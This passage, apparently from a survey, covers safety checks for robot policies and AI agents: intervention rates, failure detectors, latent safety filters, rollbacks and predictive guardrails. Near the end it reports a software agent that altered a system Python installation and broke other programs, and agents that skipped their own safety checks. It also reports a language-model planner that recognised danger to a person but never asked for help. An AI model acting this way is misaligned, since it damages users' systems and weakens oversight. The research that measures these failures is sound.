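| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, UniIntervene++ | Human control, HIL-SERL | Human control, UniIntervene++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer a ring | 83.3% | 88.3% | 39.15% | 0.30% |
| Insert a tube | 85.0% | 91.7% | 39.65% | 2.58% |
| Insert a USB plug | 90.0% | 96.7% | 51.68% | 0.96% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 85.0% | 86.7% | 63.11% | 0.01% |
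| Fold a towel | 75.0% | 85.0% | 76.57% | 0.00% |
| Average | 83.7% | 89.7% | 54.03% | 0.77% |

On the ring task, a person steered the arm for 0.30% of the 82,000 training steps, or about 24 seconds out of 131 minutes. Lin and colleagues report that most takeovers happened early, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states. Someone therefore still has to be ready to take over, and Lin and colleagues don't measure how long that person has to watch.

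Humans controlled the robot only 1% of the time, but human and automatic help together took up 56% of all steps, slightly more than the human share under HIL-SERL. On the ring task, the policy's share of control (excluding human takeovers) rose from 36% to 91% during training, as its success rate without help rose from 0% to 88%.

Most of the saving in human effort depends on CodePolicy. When Lin and colleagues removed it, the robot never succeeded at the ring or towel task, because it hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. Removing trajectory correction instead left success rates of 50% and 47%. CodePolicy helped, for example, when the gripper closed beside the ring and came up empty. An automatic method that only returned the arm to the demonstrated path carried on without the ring, whereas UniIntervene++ opened the gripper and tried again. But a designer has to provide the movements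 and object detection for every new task, so some of the human effort moves from training to preparation.

The two papers' intervention rates shouldn't be combined. On the whiteboard task, HIL-SERL's rate was 30.5% in the June paper and 63.1% in the October paper, although both used the same type of arm and controller. UniIntervene's rates on the whiteboard and tube tasks were the same in both papers (10.9% on the whiteboard), so the October paper may have reused those figures. HIL-SERL's operators decide when to take over, so its rate probably depends a good deal on the operator. A reduction from 54% to below 1% is far too large for a change of operator to explain, but that might explain smaller differences between such systems.

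### ARMADA: going back to before the mistake

A takeover doesn't help much if the person can't rescue the situation either. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, give the example of a robot that fails to hang a mug on a holder. The mug falls on its side on the table, where even a human operator has trouble picking it up with the robot's gripper. If a robot tips over a cup of marbles, steering the arm doesn't help.

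ARMADA learns by imitation, not RL. After each round of attempts, the robot trains on the original demonstrations and the new recordings, which include the human corrections. It receives no reward, so it learns what the person did but not how bad its own mistake was.

A failure detector monitors each attempt, so operators don't have to watch every robot. It compares the whole sequence so far with each demonstration, using features that the policy's own image network extracts from the camera images. The distance to the closest demonstration is the failure index $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds a limit based on earlier successful attempts, the robot joins a queue for the next free operator.

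The arm then rewinds to an earlier position. If the alarm came at step $t_0$, it goes back to

$$t^{*} = \max\{\, t : \lambda_{1:t} \le 0.2\,\lambda_{1:t_0} \,\}$$

where $\lambda_{1:t}$ is the index for the attempt up to step $t$. With an index of 0.50 at the alarm, the arm returns to the last moment when it was 0.10 or lower. The objects don't rewind with the arm, so the person puts the mug back by hand and then demonstrates the correct move from there. This gives the robot an example of what to do just before its mistake, which is more useful than a recording of somebody struggling with a fallen mug.

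Yu and colleagues tested ARMADA on four real tasks, starting from 50 demonstrations each, and ran three rounds of attempts with further training in between. The success rate improved noticeably less without rewinding, but they show this only in a chart and give no figures in the text. ARMADA's success rate rose by 25.9% on average over the three rounds, more than four times the improvement with Sirius, an earlier system that needs full-time supervision. The largest gains were on the mug and towel tasks, where Sirius hardly helped. The comparison with Sirius supports the use of rewinding but doesn't isolate its effect, because the two systems also differ in other ways.

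ARMADA's intervention rate was higher than Sirius's in the first round because of the rewinding, but it then fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. The person also has to walk to the table and restore the scene. Yu and colleagues call this a practical but temporary solution, and say their detector reacts to failures instead of predicting them. It can miss the early signs of a failure, and may raise a false alarm when the robot takes unusually long to complete a successful grasp. If the alarm comes late, a person can clean up spilled marbles in a few minutes, but rewinding the arm can't repair a broken cup.

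### A robot can be certain and wrong

Another way to decide when to call a person is to use the robot's own uncertainty. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, tried this with a VLA. The model they used, π0-FAST, produces each movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces text, and assigns a probability to every possible token. A common measure of its uncertainty is the entropy

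$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and another 1%, it is 0.06.

The simplest rule calls for help whenever the entropy is too high. Karli and colleagues compared it with a small neural network that reads entropy and three related measures for each token in turn. An expert had gone through 160 attempts at four toy-kitchen tasks and marked every step at which the robot's chosen action would not advance the task. These were the results:

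| | Entropy limit | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Steps classified correctly | 48% | 89% |
| Steps needing help that it caught | 82% | 78% |
| Calls for help that were justified | 32% | 80% |

The entropy limit caught about as many problems, but two-thirds of its calls were unnecessary. The pattern of uncertainty over a movement evidently contains more information than a single number. But the network needed the expert's step-by-step labels. A version that learned only from whether each attempt succeeded caught 19% of the steps that needed help.

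Even an accurate measure of uncertainty does not measure dead-end risk, because entropy describes only how the model divides its preference among possible movements, not what happens after the robot makes one. A robot that can pass a bowl equally well on the left or the right may have an entropy of 0.69 and would ask for confirmation needlessly, since both routes are safe. A robot that has practised only with upright pegs and finds one lying flat may still place it directly with 99% confidence. It would not ask for confirmation, even if it loses the peg one time in five.

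Yu and colleagues provide some evidence that this happens on real arms. In their tests, a detector based on uncertainty caught only 36% of failed attempts with the mug and 43% with the marbles, while ARMADA's detector caught 78% and 98%. The uncertainty-based detector seldom raised a false alarm, so the main problem was that most failing robots did not appear uncertain enough to set it off. A different measure of uncertainty might have done better.

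A robot may also ask for help too late. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that a robot model's confidence is often most reliable after the robot has made some progress on the task, when it may already have gripped the peg badly. Karli and colleagues observed that their network often called for help before a failure became irreversible, but its labels recorded a lack of progress, so it could not directly learn which mistakes a person could still undo.

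The source of a robot's uncertainty can help determine what kind of help it needs. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) distinguish uncertainty about what the user wants from a policy's inability to do it in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. A robot that doesn't know which of two cups the user meant can ask a question. If it can't grasp the cup, a person needs to take over. They also warn that an overconfident vision-language model judging proposed actions can make the robot perform worse. A robot handling fragile objects therefore needs a separate estimate of the harm an action could do, and should ask for confirmation when that estimate is high, even if its policy is certain.

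## Checks that predict harm before a pre-trained robot policy acts

Many recent systems estimate harm separately from the robot's own confidence. Before the robot carries out an action, a predictive check automatically estimates whether that action will lead to harm or a dead end. The check doesn't change the policy, which has already been trained, often by imitation. One check can therefore protect several policies, and a large model can be made safer without retraining. Researchers train some of these checks with RL and others only on labelled examples.

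### Latent safety filters

It is hard to write down which arm movements cause a spill, even though a spill is easy to see. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a robot arm to predict spills from an open bag of Skittles. The dead-end state comes before the spill. Once the arm has yanked up the closed end of the bag, slowing down or turning the bag no longer keeps the Skittles inside.

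Their filter has three learned parts:

- A world model compresses the camera images into a set of numbers, the latent state $z$, and predicts the next latent state $z'$ for any action $a$.
- A failure classifier computes a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the images already show a failure. It learns from images that people have labelled.
- A value function $V(z)$ is negative if the robot will fail whatever it does. It comes with a fallback policy, which chooses the action with the highest value.

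Leaving out randomness, the value function satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z')\right\}$$

Suppose a block is tilting but hasn't fallen, so the margin is still 0.6. If even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.3, the current state also has a value of −0.3, and the filter classifies it as a dead end. Control engineers call this calculation Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. If the values are exact, the states with values of 0 or more make up the viability kernel.

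When the policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the result, $z'$. If its value $V(z')$ is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over, much like a recovery policy. RL trains the value function and the fallback policy only on futures that the world model generates, so nothing breaks during this training. The filter works with any kind of task policy and can also correct a person steering the arm.

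As with Recovery RL's critic, a discount $\gamma$ limits how early the learned version can warn. If the margin is 1 before a failure and −1 after it, a state certain to fail in $k$ steps has the value $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, this is negative only within 13 steps of the failure. Raising the warning threshold from 0 to 0.4 extends this to 23 steps. Nakamura and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real arm to allow for numerical errors and delays.

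In the simulated manipulation test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a simple rule against contact would not have worked. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the problem only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The value function flagged it at step 14, as they began to tip. The task policy had learned by RL, with a penalty for toppling a block. These are the results for 50 starting arrangements:

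| | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With a safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With a safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter prevented 8 of 18 failures, but with 50 runs per method, chance could explain that (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.12). The safety critic used the same discounted risk formula as Recovery RL and was sensitive to its threshold. As the table shows, halving the threshold left the robot idle or unsuccessful in most runs and prevented only three more failures.

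For the Skittles test, the researchers recorded 1,300 attempts: 1,000 random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 deliberate spills. They then trained a policy to imitate demonstrations with a sealed bag, so that it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. With an open bag, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.03). In three of those 4 runs, it spilled only one Skittle. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

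### When the predicted future is wrong

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M bags, which are stiffer. In one of these cases the filter began to override the movement before the spill, but too late or with the wrong correction. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognised the bags as similar, but the world model mispredicted how they would move.

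A world model can also make a dangerous action look safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car that heads into an obstacle no car hit in the training data. In the predicted images, the car suddenly jumps to a safe spot, so the filter sees no reason to intervene. Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and to treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. The new margin is

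$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $u$ measures the disagreement, $\epsilon$ is the largest disagreement the designer accepts, and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. RL then trains the filter as before, and the fallback policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. This suits a game of Jenga, where the tower can collapse in far more ways than any set of recordings covers.

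*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts how cautious it is while the robot is working. The filter compares each predicted latent state with the one then computed from the camera images, and assumes worse outcomes when recent predictions have been poor. This helps if errors build up gradually, but not if the first bad prediction takes the robot into a dead end.

More caution also means refusing more safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many of these refusals are unavoidable with a given latent state. It sorts recorded actions into cells with similar latent states and similar movements. If a filter makes one decision per cell, it can refuse an unsafe action only by refusing every safe action in the same cell. For example, if 250 of 1,000 recorded safe actions share a cell with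 an unsafe one, such a filter must refuse at least 25% of the safe actions to stop every recorded unsafe one.

Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs on a navigation task, each using a classifier trained on labelled outcomes, without RL. The best design gave the filter its own image network, trained only to predict safety. It refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. The other two reused the world model's latent state, which may leave out details that matter only for safety. No network can recover what the camera doesn't show, such as how stiff a bag is before the arm has touched it.

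They also show how to choose the threshold. The filter scores 99 unsafe actions that were not used to train it, and the threshold is set at the fifth-lowest risk score. If the filter refuses every action that scores at least that high, it will accept a new unsafe action at most 5% of the time. This holds even for a poor classifier, though a poor one will refuse more safe actions. The guarantee requires new dangers to come from the same distribution as the 99, so it would not cover the M&Ms.

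### SafeLoop: continue, save or roll back

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLoop*, predict danger directly from recent camera images and the proposed action, without generating a future. Their system works with frozen VLAs. A risk predictor outputs four numbers:

- the probability of a *body hazard* within a fixed number of steps, such as a collision or a jammed arm
- the time until that hazard
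- the probability of an *object hazard*, such as dropping or knocking over an object
- the time until that hazard

About once a second, a small decision network uses these numbers and the arm's recent positions to choose whether the robot continues, saves its current joint positions as a checkpoint, or rolls back. In a rollback, the arm returns along a collision-free path to the checkpoint with the lowest predicted risk, and the VLA then chooses a new action. VLAs often choose actions partly at random, so the second attempt may go differently.

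Reinforcement learning trains only the decision network, and only in simulation, with rewards for completed tasks and penalties for hazards and unnecessary interventions. The predictor learns from labelled recordings.

Lou and colleagues tested three VLAs on 24 simulated tasks, with 16 random seeds per task, or 384 runs per method. Hazard rates fell by between 56% and 75%, and success hardly changed. With OpenVLA-OFT, for example, the share of runs with a body hazard fell from 22.9% to 5.7%, while the success rate went from 67.7% to 68.2%. They compared SafeLoop with other methods on a VLA called π0:

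| | Success rate | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New action from the same position | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| RL without a risk predictor | 53.9% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| SAFE detector with backtracking | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| SafeLoop with fixed thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Choosing a new action without first moving the arm back helped much less, because an arm wedged against something often stays stuck. Simply stopping when the risk was high brought the success rate close to zero.

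The RL-trained decision network did slightly better than fixed thresholds applied to the same predictions. The difference was about five successes and eight hazards of each type in 384 runs, which could be chance. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the risk predictor and the rollback. The predictor needed both images and a short history. Without images, the success rate fell to 42.7% and object hazards rose to 21.9%.

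The researchers had a real robot attempt each of three tasks 25 times: folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer. They fine-tuned the predictor on labelled real images and kept the decision network from simulation. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and the success rate stayed about the same.

### Why a rollback has to come before the drop

SafeLoop's rollback, like ARMADA's rewinding, moves only the arm, so a cup that has fallen stays on the floor. In ARMADA, a person puts the object back. SafeLoop has nobody to do this, so it has to act while the cup is still in the gripper.

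A cup that slips from a height of 30 centimetres lands a quarter of a second later, but the decision network acts only once a second. The warning therefore has to come before the grip fails, for instance when the gripper closes too near the rim. SAFE, a detector that reads a VLA's internal signals, predicted body hazards well, but its risk score often rose only after the robot had dropped the object. As a result, it has the fewest body hazards in the table but about 50% more object hazards than SafeLoop.

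Even a timely rollback only lets the policy try again. If each new attempt has an independent 40% chance of the same mistake, three attempts will all fail only about 6% of the time. But if the mistake comes from a wrong estimate of the cup's position, the VLA will probably repeat it every time. Lou and colleagues limit the number of rollbacks for this reason.

### SafeMimic: trying only actions that a critic accepts

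A robot can also use a predictive check while it adapts a task to its own body. In *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a mobile robot watches one video of a person doing a task, such as putting a pot in a sink and turning on the tap. It copies the movements, but a human grip or arm path often doesn't suit a robot, so it has to experiment:

1. The robot generates several variations of the person's next movement.
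2. Safety critics estimate the risk of each one. Separate critics cover collisions, joint limits, excessive force, lost grips and dropped objects.
3. The robot carries out the variation with the lowest risk. If every variation is too risky, it reverses its last movement and tries again from there.
4. If 50 actions bring no success, it goes back to the point where it gripped the object and tries a different grip.

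The critics come from safe RL, and the researchers trained them in simulation. The real robot searches by trial and error, without RL updates. A separate network later learns to imitate the successful attempts, and this reduced the number of exploratory actions by up to 67%.

Bahety and colleagues tested SafeMimic on seven household tasks, five times each. It completed every task at least twice and some all five times. Copying the person's movements directly never completed a task, with or without the critics. The higher success rate therefore comes from the search, especially from changing grips, which was necessary on six of the seven tasks. For example, the critics predicted that the arm would hit the edge of the sink if the robot used the person's grip on a pot, so the robot went back and gripped the pot from above.

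SafeMimic's critics greatly reduced unsafe actions, from 14.2% of actions in the same kind of search without them to 0.6%. These rates are per action, so an attempt of 100 actions, each with a 0.6% risk, has a 45% chance of including at least one unsafe action. Many unsafe actions, such as pushing a little too hard, may do no damage.

The critics also sometimes rejected safe movements, and direct copying got further without them on some parts of the tasks. Their formula covers only the next action, so it can detect a movement that hits the sink but not one that makes a collision unavoidable several movements later. Reversing a movement can close a drawer again, but Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that it can't bring back a dropped object.

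### WAtcher: predicting the outcome of each short movement

Some newer robot policies generate a short video of the future along with their actions. Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, use such a policy to check itself. The policy proposes a sequence of 16 commands, and its video network then generates a rough picture of where those commands would lead. A small separate network, Safe-Guard, reads the current images, the commands and the predicted picture. It gives a risk score $r_k$ to each command and a score $r_{\text{all}}$ to the sequence as a whole, and combines them as

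$$\rho = \max\left(\max_k r_k,\ r_{\text{all}}\right)$$

One dangerous command is enough to stop the whole sequence. The overall score covers dangers that build up, such as an object slowly slipping. If $\rho$ reaches a threshold, the arm retreats a short way and the policy proposes something else. In simulation, the robot stops after three rejections in a row. The check adds 32 milliseconds to a decision that already takes 92.

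WAtcher involves no RL. Safe-Guard learned from about 25,000 labelled examples, 7,392 of them dangerous. A program created these by altering good demonstrations, for instance by opening the gripper slightly while it carried an object, then running the altered movements and recording what happened. A movement counts as dangerous only if it led to an event such as a collision or a fall, or came too close to a person or animal.

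The closed-loop tests include a control that many studies of safety checks lack. A robot that often retreats will have fewer accidents even if it retreats at the wrong moments, so Shan and colleagues also rejected the same share of movements at random. Each figure in the table comes from 80 simulated trials:

| | Trials with a hazard, standard scenes | Trials with a hazard, varied scenes | Success, standard scenes | Success, varied scenes |
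|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 21.3% | 27.5% | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| Random rejection | 18.8% | 25.0% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Safe-Guard | 6.3% | 10.0% | 88.8% | 82.5% |
| Perfect detector | 2.5% | 3.8% | 90.0% | 85.0% |

Random rejection achieved little, so Safe-Guard's benefit comes from choosing the right movements to reject. In the last row, even a detector that rejected exactly the dangerous movements left two or three hazardous trials out of 80. Perhaps the robot had already entered a dead-end state in those trials, or the retreat caused the accident.

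In a larger test of 400 varied trials, Safe-Guard reduced the share of trials with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8%. The improvement was smaller on four tasks it had not trained on, from 29.8% to 17.3%. Falling objects were harder to prevent than collisions. A conventional collision check with exact knowledge of the scene reduced the number of trials with contacts from 52 to 11, but reduced trials with a lost or falling object only from 56 to 49, compared with 25 for Safe-Guard. The predicted picture helped most with lost or falling objects, since commands alone rarely show that an object will slip.

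In 60 trials of three dangerous situations on a real arm, hazards fell from 43 to 6 with Safe-Guard. It raised 3 false alarms in 60 harmless trials. In ordinary use, the robot completed 74.0% of its tasks with the check and 75.5% without it.

General-purpose AI models without special training were much worse than Safe-Guard at judging whether a proposed movement was dangerous. On 300 questions, Safe-Guard had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on dangerous and on safe movements) of 94.2%. Without predicted pictures or examples, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3%. With more information and one example per category, the best general-purpose model tested reached 81.0%.

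### Counting success and safety together

SafeLoop kept success rates steady while hazards fell, but two separate averages don't reveal how often the robot finished *safely*. If a share $S$ of runs succeed and a share $H$ contain a hazard, the share that succeed without a hazard lies between

$$S - H \quad \text{and} \quad \min(S,\ 1-H)$$

For π0 alone, $S$ is 59.4%. $H$ is between 30.2% and 51.0%, depending on how many runs had both kinds of hazard, so the safe success rate could be anything from 8.4% to 59.4%. With SafeLoop, the safe success rate is between 47.6% and 59.6%. SafeLoop probably raised the rate a lot, but the two ranges overlap, so it may not have risen at all.

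*ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measures task success and safety together. It has 23 simulated manipulation tasks in which a multimodal language model plans the robot's actions, with no RL. Each task has one test for the goal and another for safety, and a run counts as a *safe success* only if it passes both. In one task, the robot has to water a plant near a power strip, and the safe way is to move the strip first.

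With an easy-to-grip watering can, GPT-4o mini watered the plant in all 100 runs and never moved the strip to safety, so its success rate was 100% and its safe success rate was 0%. GPT-4o also watered the plant every time, and its safe success rate was 73%. A can that was harder to grip lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate to 64% but raised its safe success rate to 36%. Comparing only success rates would make the easier can look better for this model.

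Recognising a danger wasn't enough either. In a task where the robot cuts fruit near a person, GPT-4o mini identified the danger to the person in all 100 runs but never requested help, and every run ended in an unsafe state. GPT-4o also identified the danger every time, requested help in 88 runs, and completed 80 safely. In the watering task with the harder grip, GPT-4o mini often planned to move the power strip but left out picking it up.

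Measuring only safety is just as misleading. When the instructions stressed the danger, GPT-4o ended more runs safely on a set of four tasks, but it left many more tasks unfinished, so its safe success rate fell by 38 percentage points. The same instructions raised the safe success rate of a smaller model, Qwen 7B, by 28 points. The benchmark judges safety by the final state, so it can miss a danger that arose and passed during the run.

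All of these language models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the gap between completing tasks and completing them safely remains. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra on simulated household tasks. It completed 97.5% of them, but only 27.5% of its runs were confirmed as both successful and safe.

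### Predictive guardrails for software agents

That study is mainly about whether predictions make AI agents safer, mostly agents that work with software. Such agents can also reach dead ends. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changed a computer's main Python installation to get one project running. The change looked like a harmless upgrade, but it broke other programs that depended on the old version, and repairing the damage could mean reinstalling the system. SafePred uses a language model to predict the short-term and long-term consequences of each action, and sends risky actions back to the agent with advice. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks.

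Zhao and colleagues tested this approach in three settings, in which the agent had no predictions, could request one, or had to pass a predictive check before acting. Neither the checks nor the agents learned by RL during the tests. The table compares the first and third settings. The first two pairs of columns give scores out of 100 on office-style computer tasks, and the last pair gives the share of household runs confirmed as safe successes.

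| Agent | Safety, no check | Safety, check | Completion, no check | Completion, check | Safe household success, no check | Safe household success, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

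The compulsory check made all four agents safer on the computer tasks, though three of them completed less. On the household tasks, it raised only Gemini's safe success rate. With the check, the models had to process 6.31 times as much text on the computer tasks and 3.15 times as much on the household tasks. Optional predictions helped less. They lowered the safety scores of two agents on the computer tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra never requested one on the household tasks.

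One reason is that the predictions were often poor, especially several steps ahead. Overall accuracy can hide this. If 10% of actions are dangerous, a model that calls every action safe is 90% accurate but detects no danger. Several of the seven models tested stayed fairly steady in accuracy when predicting further ahead, but missed many more of the dangerous cases.

The agents also made little use of the predictions' content. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations given to Qwen with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, the safety score was 90.1 and the completion score only 13.7. Much of the improvement in safety can therefore come from obstructing the agent, regardless of the prediction's content. WAtcher's random-rejection test rules out this explanation for its own results, and a similar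 control would be useful for the other robot checks. In some recorded runs, the agents skipped their own checks because the predicted risk was low.

The researchers also tested giving the agent the actual result of each proposed action, which they got by running the action in a copy of the environment first. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. The test covered only one action at a time, and an action can work as intended but cause trouble several steps later. For example, the Python upgrade would probably have passed this check because the project ran.
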